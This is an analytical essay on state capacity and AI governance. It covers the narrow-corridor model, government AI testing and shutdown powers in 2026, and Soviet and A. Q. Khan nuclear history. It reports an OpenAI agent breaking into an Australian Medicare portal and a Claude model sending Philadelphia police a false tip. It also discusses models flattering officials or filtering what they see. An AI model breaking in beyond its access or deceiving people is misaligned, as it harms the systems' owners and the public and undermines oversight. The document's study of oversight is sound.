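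In 1291, men from three Swiss valleys swore to defend one another and to settle their disputes by arbitration. They also refused judges who had bought their office or came from outside, which undercut their overlords, the Habsburg dukes of Austria. The valleys already had assemblies where people governed themselves directly, so society was strong and the state barely existed. The Habsburgs' repeated attacks gave the valleys and nearby cities a reason to unite, and from 1415 their delegates met regularly.

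Brandenburg-Prussia was closer to balance when Frederick William came to power in 1640, during a war that may have killed half of Brandenburg's people. He wanted a better army and had to negotiate the taxes for it with the Estates, assemblies in which the nobility had its own chamber. In 1653 the Estates of Brandenburg granted him 530,000 thalers over six years and let his own officials collect the money. In return, the nobles paid no tax. Once he had these collectors, he began to tax without the Estates' consent. His government arrested or intimidated leading opponents, and by 1659 the Estates dealt only with local matters. His successors expanded the army from about 30,000 men in 1713 to 80,000 in 1740.

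In Montenegro the clans were so strong that the ruling bishop could not give them orders. War with the Ottoman Empire led tribal chiefs to declare their unity in 1796 and set up a 50-member council two years later, but this did not produce a working state. When Prince Danilo tried to raise taxes in 1853, several clans revolted, and in 1860 a member of one of them assassinated him.

The history fits the model well, partly because Acemoglu and Robinson chose the cases and judged each country's starting position knowing how it turned out. Their evidence that Switzerland had a more capable state than Prussia is also thin. They put Prussian tax revenue at 5 percent of national income in 1860 and Swiss revenue at about 10 percent, but the recorded Swiss figure is 1.8 percent and covers only the central government. They infer the rest from the known importance of local taxes and from modern data,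 which show that in 1965 local income taxes raised over 11 times as much as federal ones.

The evidence from the courts is more convincing. Prussian landlords ran the courts that judged their own serfs, while Swiss communes elected their magistrates. Prussian rulers also kept reissuing the same regulations because people had not obeyed them. A ruler with a large army could still have trouble governing a village, which matters for any technology that people use far from the capital.

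An earlier draft of *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States* suggests three more recent examples: Botswana became inclusive after independence, while the Central African Republic became weak and Rwanda became despotic.

### Must a strong state come first?

The political scientists Samuel Huntington and Francis Fukuyama argue that powerful leaders have to build the state before democracy can work. Courts and voters cannot control a government that controls nothing itself. If people gain the vote before a professional civil service exists, parties can reward their supporters with government jobs, and those supporters then resist reform. South Korea is a good example, because it built a capable state under authoritarian governments before becoming a democracy in the late 1980s.

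Acemoglu and Robinson reply that when rulers become too strong, both state capacity and democracy stop developing. They point to research on former communist countries, which found that capacity grew where parties competed, as in Hungary and Poland, but not where one party dominated. South Korea is inconclusive evidence because students and workers challenged the government for decades, so the country may have stayed close to balance even under military rule. It shows that a despotic state can become an inclusive one, but it doesn't justify giving a government unchecked power in the expectation that it will accept limits later, since many governments that gained such power never did.

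China is a harder case for the model. Acemoglu and Robinson classify it as despotic, yet its government builds railways and power stations on a huge scale and, as the health codes showed, can reach individual citizens in days. A state's despotism therefore doesn't show that it lacks capacity. Green (2024), in *Are we allowed to be unimpressed by Nobel prize winners?*, made a related complaint that their earlier book, *Why Nations Fail*, struggled to explain China's sustained rise. Acemoglu and Robinson could answer that China would be even more capable with a stronger society, but nobody can observe that alternative. Competition with other countries may also give China's leaders a motive to build that the simplest model leaves out.

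Another objection is that the state and society are not separate. Wang points out in *State-in-Society 2.0* that officials have family and local ties that divide their loyalties, and that prominent people outside government often carry out its work. He also finds it "too stylized" to describe Chinese history as unbroken state domination since the Qin dynasty, over two thousand years ago. If he is right, a single score for each side leaves out the relationships that determine whether an order from the capital takes effect.

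McCloskey, in *The statist neo-institutionalism of Acemoglu and Robinson*, thinks Acemoglu and Robinson are too fond of a growing state and pay too little attention to ideas, especially liberalism. On this view, people may restrain a government because they believe it has no right to do certain things, as well as because they are organised enough to resist. Catalyst's *Book Review* of *The Narrow Corridor*, Acemoglu and Robinson's 2019 book on the same theme, objects that they define state capacity loosely and often fail to name the institutions that create it. These gaps make it hard to measure state capacity in a real country.

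### Placing a real state

No published measure corresponds exactly to s or x, but several come close.

The usual first measure of state capacity is tax revenue as a share of GDP, because to collect tax a government must find people, assess what they owe and make them pay. Acemoglu and Robinson put this share at close to 50 percent in western and northern Europe and less than 10 percent in many sub-Saharan African countries. The World Bank's government effectiveness indicator assesses the quality of public services, the civil service and policy-making by combining surveys and expert ratings.

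The most useful source on societal capacity is Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg that asks country experts to rate political institutions. Its indices of judicial and legislative constraints estimate how far courts and parliaments can hold a government to account. Its civil society index covers whether people can form organisations freely, whether the government represses those organisations, and how many people take part in them.

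Switzerland, China and Somalia are among the examples in Acemoglu and Robinson's 2018 diagram. The tax shares below are rounded figures from the early 2020s, and the other entries are broad bands. A full assessment should replace them with scores from the latest annual releases.

| | Switzerland | China | Somalia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax share of GDP | About 27% | About 20%, including social contributions | Under 5% |
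| Government effectiveness | Near the top | Above the middle | Near the bottom |
| Courts and legislature as a constraint | Strong | Very weak | Weak |
| Organised civil society | Free and active | Tightly controlled | Limited by conflict and insecurity |
| Placement | Inclusive | Despotic | Weak |

The three countries are so different that placing them is easy, but each score needs interpretation. Switzerland's tax share is well below France's, which is above 40 percent, though few people would call the Swiss state less capable. Swiss residents have to buy health insurance from private insurers, and their premiums do not count as tax. Swiss voters may also prefer lower taxes. China's tax share leaves out much of the money the government gets from state-owned companies and from selling land-use rights.

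The civil society score may be most misleading for Somalia. Clans there settle disputes, protect their members and limit what the government can do, so in the model they are a large part of society's strength. An index of civic organisations captures little of this. The armed group al-Shabaab taxes businesses, so tax collection is possible in Somalia even where the official government cannot do it.

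More generally, these measures have no common unit. The model's predictions depend on the gap between the strength of the state (s) and the strength of society (x), but a V-Dem score can't be subtracted from a tax share. The measures can show which kind of state a country resembles, but not how large a shock would turn it into another kind. Changes over five or ten years are often more informative than a single year's scores. If government effectiveness is rising while the scores for courts and civil society fall, the country is moving towards despotism even if it still looks inclusive.

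National scores also hide differences within a country. A state may collect taxes well but have no agency that can inspect an AI developer. The experts who rate states may assume that a rich country must be well governed. Someone assessing a state should therefore check the scores against a few specific events, for example by finding out whether the government managed to collect a particular tax or obeyed a particular court ruling.

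### Advanced AI as a shock

Bullock and colleagues think about artificial general intelligence (AGI) using Acemoglu and Robinson's narrow corridor, the range in which state and society are balanced enough for liberty to last. They define AGI as an AI system that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. The corridor model can make their argument more precise, although they do not calculate anything with it.

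In the numerical example, a technology that added 0.2 to both sides would leave the gap between them unchanged, so the effect depends on which side gains more and how soon. AI could also lower one side's cost of building capacity. If it halved the elite's cost, a despotic state would settle at a capacity of about 0.61 instead of 0.40, and the inclusive state's advantage would shrink.

Bullock and colleagues expect AI to change legibility, James C. Scott's term for how much of its society a government can see, count and record. A government can only regulate what it can measure, and AI could analyse far more records than officials could read. But people can also use AI to hide, for example by creating false identities or complicated financial structures. Billions of AI agents acting for their users might produce more activity than any government agency could follow. They expect a "legibility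 arms race", and their evidence is an analogy with money. Electronic payments made it easier for governments to trace spending, while cryptocurrencies gave people new ways to launder it. The analogy makes it plausible that both sides will gain from AI, but we can't tell from it which will gain more.

Police often look at camera footage only after someone reports a crime, because watching every camera constantly would take too many people. An AI model could do this. Bullock and colleagues expect governments to respond both by enforcing existing rules more strictly and by monitoring things they previously ignored. This might lead to "perfect enforcement", in which the state punishes every minor offence. Many laws are tolerable only because officials overlook small violations, so perfect enforcement could make them much harsher without any change to their text.

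Bullock and colleagues illustrate this with Tesla's driver-assistance software. Many people roll slowly through a stop sign when the junction is empty, which is illegal but rarely leads to a fine. In 2022 the US road safety regulator had Tesla recall software that did the same. Tesla had deliberately included this feature, which let cars roll through some junctions at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Bullock and colleagues mistakenly write that the software learned the habit from recordings of human drivers. The correction makes the example more useful. A police officer has to catch drivers one at a time, but the regulator could stop nearly 54,000 cars from breaking the rule by having Tesla change one piece of software.

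The recall is evidence that regulators can enforce a rule this completely when a company controls the behaviour through software, but not that governments will do the same to people, who would probably object to a fine for every rolling stop. Bullock and colleagues see a possible benefit in that reaction, because strict enforcement could expose bad laws and lead legislators to change them. That is more likely in an inclusive state, where people can vote out the legislators. A despotic government benefits from a law that everyone breaks, because it can punish anyone it chooses.

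AI could also change how governments make individual decisions. Bullock and colleagues describe the US tax agency's automated audits of people who claim a tax credit for low earners. The software selects these people partly because their tax returns are simple enough for it to check, and the burden falls heavily on Black single mothers. A more capable system might ignore trivial errors and examine the complicated returns of the rich, but this improvement is still a prediction. It also depends on the agency choosing to make audits fairer, because it could just as easily use the same software to examine journalists' returns.

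The evidence on office work comes mostly from outside government. Bullock and colleagues cite an experiment with over 750 management consultants, in which those with AI help completed 12.2 percent more tasks and produced work of over 40 percent higher quality. They did worse than consultants without AI on tasks that were beyond its abilities at the time. Today's models are much more capable, but an agency still has reason to test a system on its own cases before using it.

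The change could be larger for whole agencies. A traditional agency has many officials who deal with the public and use their own judgement. Bullock and colleagues expect AI to speed up the shift to centralised agencies in which a computer system makes most decisions. This could make decisions faster and more consistent, but it would also let a few people at the top change thousands of decisions at once, with fewer officials able to object or leak. They consider this concentration of control perhaps the most important concern about AI inside government.

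In 2023 the US government listed over 1,000 of its own uses of AI, including crop forecasts, translation and fraud detection. Bullock and colleagues found that most of these systems processed data or advised officials, and that none involved an agent completing varied, complex tasks on its own. Capable agents have become available since then. But when a tax department tried fraud-detection software, it acted late on correct warnings, which suggests that an agency also has to change its procedures before it gains much from AI agents.

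AI could also strengthen society. According to research cited by Bullock and colleagues, factory employment made mass protest easier to organise and harder to suppress, and so made democracy more likely. They think organisations that run thousands of AI agents might coordinate people even more effectively. The same tools could help armed groups or coup plotters, so Bullock and colleagues also worry about a state too weak to govern. Some evidence supports the historical link between technology and protest, but the forecast about AI agents is speculation. Societal power could also fall if governments came to depend less on their citizens' work.

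Their most speculative proposal is a "digital twin", an AI model of one citizen's political preferences that could answer consultations or even vote when that person lacked the time. Researchers have tested simple versions. In one study, language models gave fairly consistent results when they simulated elections with simple ballots, though this is far from representing each voter accurately. Bullock and colleagues ask whether such proxies would be accurate, whether others could manipulate them, and whether people would lose something by no longer taking part themselves. If the government ran the proxies, it could influence the votes that are supposed to restrain it, and society would lose power even if participation appeared to rise.

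## Checking whether a government can detect and stop a dangerous AI system

Tax revenue and expert ratings give a rough idea of how capable a state is, but they don't show whether it could deal with a dangerous AI model. To deal with one, a government must be able to test models before release, find out quickly when one causes trouble, employ people who understand what happened, and lawfully shut it down. Events in 2026 tested all four abilities in several rich countries.

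### Testing before release

In a pre-release test, government specialists try to make a new model do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network or explain how to grow a deadly virus, while the developer can still fix the model or hold it back. The UK's AI Security Institute, set up for this work in November 2023, reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models and attracting skilled people who could earn more in the private sector. In October the government promised another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but did not say how many years it would cover.

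The United States has most of the leading developers but a much smaller agency than Britain. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence". ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. In April the government hired and fired a director within days. A successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since.

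The European Union's AI Office enforces the 2024 AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. India, a lower-middle-income country, announced its IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025. The institute relies on a network of universities and other partners.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISSI | EU AI Office | IndiaAI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff (June 2026) | Small, with no permanent director (November 2026) | Over 125, including policy staff (2025) | Researchers at partner institutions (2025) |
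| Budget | £66 million a year (June 2026), plus £120 million (October 2026) | $10 million a year (November 2026) | €46.5 million in initial funding (2024) | About $2.5 million over five years for India's AI safety programme (2024) |
| Access to models | Voluntary, and in doubt in September 2026 | Voluntary agreements with five developers (May 2026) | Can demand documents and access (since August 2026) | No legal right of access (2025) |
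| Incident reports | No general duty on AI developers (November 2026) | No general federal duty on AI developers (November 2026) | Developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents (since August 2025) | Organisations must report cyber incidents to another agency within six hours (since 2022) |
| Power to halt a model | None (November 2026) | None of its own (November 2026) | The Commission can order a model off the EU market (since August 2026) | None of its own, but the government can block online services (since 2009) |

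The British institute has the money and the experts but depends on companies' consent. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports in September that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. In October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) described press reports that the White House had blocked British officials from testing advanced American models and was now reversing its decision. British access therefore depended on a foreign government as well as on the companies, and the institute's budget and staff list would not have shown this.

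*Guardrails for growth* (2026), by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists gaps in the country's ability to detect and stop a dangerous AI system. These include legal powers to obtain models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, mandatory incident reports and a power to stop a system. Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) reports that the government has proposed a power to inspect and test AI companies, but it is not yet law.

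The US centre also relies on agreements with AI companies. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) adds that earlier deals with Anthropic and OpenAI continued on new terms. All these deals let the government examine models before public release without giving it a veto.

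### Enough money and independence to understand the results

A badly funded test can be worse than none if it makes a dangerous model look safe. An AI agent with more computing time can try more ways into a network, so a tester who stops early may miss an attack that would have worked. In July 2026 the British institute warned that low-budget tests could understate cyber risks for this reason, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). This matters especially for an agency whose $10 million a year must cover salaries, computing and everything else.

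Good staff don't remove the uncertainty either. In November the British institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. In the letter, quoted in the Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute also described itself as "highly uncertain" whether AI would outrun human control. This doesn't mean the institute is failing, since a weaker agency might not have known enough to give the warning.

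Specialists also need to be free to report bad news. By August the US centre had stopped publishing its assessments of some AI systems, and members of Congress were asking why. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. Critics told the Associated Press (carried by ABC News) that the administration might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but a larger budget would not help the public much if the results stayed secret.

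The centre's remit creates another conflict. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among the centre's duties both evaluating dangerous capabilities and protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. An official who finds a serious flaw in an American model also gives foreign regulators a reason to restrict it.

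### Who found out about the 2026 incidents, and when

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The portal belonged to Services Australia, which runs Medicare. OpenAI later found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed the breach from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

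| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| Agency staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The agency confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office learns of it | 19 September | 92 |

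The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to warn the government (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The dates support his complaint, since 83 of the 92 days passed before the company told anyone in government. But Services Australia had not noticed the break-in to its own portal, and might never have noticed if OpenAI had not reported it. OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. The agency then took four days to confirm the problem, and four more passed before the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it.

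OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach, which a review of billions of agent runs uncovered, and then at least another 29 days to report it. A legal deadline could have shortened only the reporting delay. To find the breach sooner, OpenAI would have needed to monitor its agents while they worked, or Services Australia would have needed to monitor its portal more closely.

A pre-release test might not have helped, because OpenAI was already using the agent internally, before or without any release. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of controls on such internal use as another gap in British law.

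In October, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026). One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, had sent Philadelphia police a false tip in July through a police website about unsolved murders (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The police had marked the tip as spam, and they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

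The police handled the tip well without knowing where it came from, which is the kind of resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But only Anthropic's records could show that the tip came from an AI model, so the police could not know whether other tips did too. Haiku 4.5 had been available to the public since October 2025 and was one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a government that watched only the newest and most powerful systems would have missed it.

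OpenAI and Anthropic acted earlier when their models found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. They told the US government themselves, and they say there is no immediate threat to the public. The New York Times reported in early December that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, had asked them to pause this research and leave further work to a small team in contact with the agency. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards, but they did not announce a pause.

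The US government learned of this danger before anyone is known to have used it, and the NSA had staff who could understand it. But the government knew only because two companies chose to report it. The NSA also has a reason to want a weakness kept secret, because it could use the weakness to read other people's messages. A government that relies on an intelligence agency to understand AI may therefore tell its citizens very little of what it knows.

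### What three American states require

Several American states now require large AI developers to report some dangers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must:

- publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
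- publish a report on each new frontier model, with a summary of their risk assessment
- send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months
- report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The law also protects employees who report dangers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

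New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same revenue threshold. It sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in 2025 also banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban.

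Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, which no other state had required, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws rely heavily on trusting the company. In California the developer writes its own framework, decides what level of risk is acceptable, tests its own models and judges whether an event counts as an incident. The state can punish a company for breaking its published promises or making false statements, but only if someone finds out. An employee may be the only person able to reveal a violation, so the whistleblower protection is more important than it looks. The Illinois audits should help, although a company could faithfully follow a weak framework and still be dangerous.

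Incidents like the Medicare breach can fall outside the rules. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers catastrophic harm, stolen or altered models that lead to injury, loss of control that leads to injury, and models that deceive their own developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. On the known facts, the breach and the false tip in Philadelphia probably don't meet this definition, so OpenAI and Anthropic could probably have kept both from California's government without breaking SB 53.

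Even if the breach had qualified, the benefit would have been modest. Counted from 12 August, California's deadline would have brought the report forward by 14 days and New York's by 26. The report would also have gone to a US state rather than to Australia.

The fines are small too. A $1 million fine is 0.01 percent of annual revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion a year. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, which would be $300 million for the same company.

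### Stopping a system

Of the four governments in the table, only the EU has a law designed for taking a dangerous general-purpose model off the market. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the developer can challenge the order in court. An order can't remove the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The power is also poorly suited to agents that a developer uses only internally, since the AI Act mainly covers models on the EU market.

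India's Information Technology Act gives the government a blunter power to block public access to an online service on grounds such as national security. The government used it against TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps in 2020, and could block a foreign chatbot in the same way without understanding the model. But a block would not stop the model from running abroad, and the grounds are broad enough for a government to use against a service that its critics rely on.

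Every government has limited power to stop a system run from another country. Australia could repair its portal, but OpenAI is an American company, so shutting down the agent would have required its cooperation or the US government's. For most countries, stopping a frontier system depends on quickly reaching the right person in California or Washington. An assessor can check whether the government has a named contact at each large developer and whether someone answers at night.

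The US government has jurisdiction over the companies but no law designed to halt a dangerous model, so it relies on informal pressure. Bills that would create such a law were still before Congress in early December 2026. If the press reports are right, the White House could keep British officials from accessing American models just by objecting. The NSA's request to pause cryptography research had less effect. Informal pressure can work faster than a legal order, but nobody can appeal it, and a company that feels strong enough can ignore it.

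### The Chancellor Trap

A government could have good staff and strong legal powers and still lose track of what its own software is doing. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, argues that officials can keep the formal right to decide while real control passes to whoever prepares their decisions. The name comes from imperial China, where emperors had the final say but could not read every report from such a large territory. Niu finds three ways in which their subordinates gained control:

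- In the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court and called it a horse. He later prosecuted the officials who had said it was a deer, and the rest became terrified of him.
- Tang emperors used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military messages, because the civil service was too slow. The eunuchs came to decide which reports the emperor saw first.
- In the Ming dynasty, secretaries drafted replies for the emperor to approve. Accepting a draft took much less effort than working out a different answer.

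Niu sees the same dangers in AI systems that help officials. A model trained on human ratings may learn to tell users what they want to hear. Search software chooses which documents an official reads, and a language model writes the first draft of the decision. The official still signs the decision, but may not know what the software left out. Mann's distinction between two kinds of power does not quite cover this, because the state can still carry out decisions everywhere while the people at the top no longer really make them.

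Niu also expects such systems to make failures harder to see. If an agency's software keeps errors and complaints from reaching a minister or a newspaper, the public record will show few problems whether or not the agency is safe.

To test this, Niu used data on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. The AI Incident Database collects AI failures from news stories and other public sources, and Niu checked whether it recorded at least one incident in each country each year. Niu compared this with the country's score a year earlier on a United Nations index of online government services, which runs from 0 to 1. Within the same country, the chance of a recorded incident was about 10 percentage points lower when the previous year's score was 0.1 higher.

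The statistical evidence is weak. The main estimate is −1.004 with a standard error of 0.498, which is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. With only ten countries, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of a 0.1 increase runs from a fall of about 21 percentage points to a rise of about 1. A second version of the test narrowly meets the 5 percent standard, but it uses only six countries because the other four had incidents either every year or never. Methods of this kind tend to make results look more certain than they are when there are so few countries.

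The data have other problems. The UN publishes its index only every two years, so at most half of the 80 yearly observations contain a new score. It also rescales the index each time against the best and worst countries, so a country's score can change even if its services do not. And many entries in the incident database concern private products, such as self-driving cars and chatbots, and putting more government forms online would probably not hide incidents involving these products.

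Niu found no clear link between online services and the number of incidents per million people. Niu describes this test as covering only years with a recorded incident, but it uses all 80 observations, including some from years without one. Niu calls the whole exercise a "plausibility probe" and accepts that it cannot show whether a government is safer or its incidents are just reported less often.

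The argument depends more on two scandals. The Dutch tax authority used software that treated dual nationality as a risk indicator for childcare benefit fraud, and it pursued innocent families for debts they could not pay. In Australia, the department that later became Services Australia ran a scheme known as Robodebt, which calculated welfare debts by averaging people's yearly income and produced false debts for people whose pay varied. Officials in both countries could in principle review individual cases, but citizens had to prove the software's result wrong.

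Robodebt fits the theory less well than Niu suggests. Victims organised a public campaign in early 2017, newspapers covered it, and the national ombudsman published a critical report that April. The government still chose to keep using the method until late 2019. A royal commission later found that officials had received legal advice against the scheme before it began. Better software records would have helped the victims prove their cases, but would not have forced ministers to listen.

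Niu's idea may apply even better to governments and AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic ran the agents, searched the logs and decided what to tell the Australian government and the Philadelphia police, much as the Tang eunuchs decided which reports reached the emperor. A government can correct for this only if it has its own sources of information, such as inspectors, whistleblowers or monitoring of its own networks.

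Niu recommends that government AI systems keep a record of the documents they found but left out, and that officials give reasons before approving a high-risk decision. An assessor can test this by picking a few decisions that an agency made with AI help and asking the responsible official to show what the software excluded and when someone last overruled it.

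## Testing for failure through weakness

The governments that struggled with AI in 2026 were mostly rich and stable, and they could at least pay their inspectors. A weak state may be unable even to guard dangerous materials, pay the people who know how to use them, or police the places where someone might build a weapon. It may also sign international agreements that it can't carry out, because it doesn't control everything they cover. Anyone who accepts this argument will want to strengthen weak states before a dangerous technology reaches them.

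The break-up of the Soviet Union comes closest to a full test, because a nuclear superpower ceased to exist in December 1991 with its weapons still in place.

### What the Soviet Union left behind

Allison (2012), in *What Happened to the Soviet Superpower's Nuclear Arsenal?*, counts about 35,000 nuclear weapons at thousands of sites across eleven time zones. At least 22,000 were tactical weapons, meant for the battlefield, and some would have fitted in a duffel bag. The strategic weapons were larger and meant for distant cities and military bases. Allison puts 3,200 of these outside Russia, in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, mostly on missiles. A CIA list from September 1991, described in the National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016), gives a slightly higher figure of 3,429.

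In December 1991 the US defence secretary, Dick Cheney, said on television that if the Soviets had 25,000 nuclear weapons and kept control of 99 percent of them, they could still lose 250. With Allison's total of 35,000, the same rate would have left 350 missing. Thirty years later, Allison (2021) reported in *Good News from the Russian Front* that nobody had found any outside Russian control.

Nuclear material did go missing. In 1993 a Russian naval officer stole four kilograms of highly enriched uranium, less than a bomb would need, and a military investigator remarked that potatoes would have been harder to steal. A US embassy cable from 1994 helps explain the weak security. The Soviet Union had protected its nuclear sites by isolating them and having the secret police watch everyone, so it had never installed many of the safeguards that American sites used. In Mann's terms, it had relied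 on despotic power instead of fences and inventories, which left little to prevent theft once that power was gone.

In July 1993 the minister of atomic energy told President Boris Yeltsin that staff at two nuclear weapons centres had not received that month's pay. The government knew how bad conditions were but felt powerless to help, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge*. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* describes a later survey of 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists, in which 21 percent were likely to consider moving to a country such as Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. Those with experience of weapons work were no more willing than the rest.

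### How much credit outside help deserves

In late 1991 two US senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, attached an amendment to a defence spending bill that let the Pentagon use $400 million of its own budget to help secure and destroy Soviet weapons. The Nunn–Lugar programme later grew to about $1 billion a year, and Allison puts the cost of this and related programmes at $20 billion over two decades. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) lists the programme's achievements, and its figures are final, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

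| | Number around 1994 | Dealt with by May 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads deactivated | 13,300 | 7,616 |
| Intercontinental missiles destroyed | 1,473 | 926 |
| Missile silos eliminated | 831 | 498 |
| Bombers eliminated | 233 | 155 |
| Missile submarines destroyed | 48 | 33 |
| Nuclear test tunnels and holes sealed | 194 | 194 |

These totals are impressive as disarmament, but they are weak evidence about theft, because submarines and silos were not realistic targets for thieves. How much credit the programme deserves depends on which danger is being considered.

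The tactical weapons were the easiest to steal, and Russia dealt with them mostly on its own. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its tactical weapons from forces around the world, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, answered with a similar plan a week later. By about the end of 1992, Russian forces had brought back some 14,000 warheads from the other republics by truck, train and aircraft. Legal restrictions and bureaucracy were still slowing the American programme then, so Bush's announcement probably helped more than the money did.

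Outside help made more difference in Ukraine, which had inherited enough strategic weapons to become the world's third-largest nuclear power. Some Ukrainians wanted to keep them to deter Russia, and the American political scientist John Mearsheimer publicly agreed. Allison, then an assistant secretary of defence, warned Ukrainian officials that taking control of the missiles could provoke a Russian attack. The United States also offered aid and closer relations if Ukraine gave up the weapons. Ukraine agreed in January 1994, and the last warheads left by the end of 1996.

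But Konstantin Morozov, Ukraine's defence minister at the time, did not include American money among the three main reasons he later gave Allison for giving up the weapons. He named the unpredictable consequences of claiming command of them, Ukraine's need to comply with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its inability to maintain them, so the state's weakness was part of why it gave up its arsenal.

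The agreement also complicates the idea that weak states can't keep promises. In return for the warheads, Russia and the United States gave assurances of Ukraine's independence and territorial integrity. Ukraine kept its promise, but Russia, the much stronger state, seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

Nuclear material inside Russia was the hardest problem and the one where foreign aid mattered longest. Around the end of 2004, after thirteen years, the work of securing it was only half done, and enough material for 44,000 weapons was still vulnerable. If no terrorist group got enough for a bomb in that time, the programme was only part of the reason. Allison gives a large share of the credit to the nuclear workers who stayed honest while they went unpaid. Luck must have helped too. The CIA had judged in 1991 that controls were generally adequate unless there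 was a crisis such as a nationwide civil war, and no such war happened.

In the survey, scientists with Western grants were less willing to work in the countries it named, while Russian grants made no clear difference. That is decent evidence that the aid worked, although the grants may have gone to scientists who already had good reasons to stay.

The Soviet case therefore supports the argument about weak states less clearly than Cheney expected. The collapsing state kept control of its weapons because the military units that guarded and moved warheads kept working. Someone assessing a weak state should look for the equivalent units, and find out who pays their staff and whether the staff would still come to work if the pay stopped.

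### The A. Q. Khan network

Pakistan had almost the opposite problem. The state held together, and its army and scientists built a nuclear bomb, but the man in charge of enriching the uranium sold the technology abroad.

Abdul Qadeer Khan left his job at a Dutch enrichment plant in the mid-1970s with lists of its suppliers and probably its blueprints, according to *A review of Nuclear Black Markets* (Mian, 2007). Pakistan soon put him in charge of its secret enrichment project, which bought parts from European and American companies. Khan and his suppliers later sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. They also sold at least one weapon design.

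*Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* (Fitzpatrick, 2007) describes a state-controlled operation that gradually turned into a mostly private criminal business. Khan's purchases for Pakistan's own bomb had official approval and funding, but his sales to Libya were almost entirely private. Fitzpatrick thinks Libya could have had a bomb by 2007 if Muammar Gaddafi had not given up the programme in 2003.

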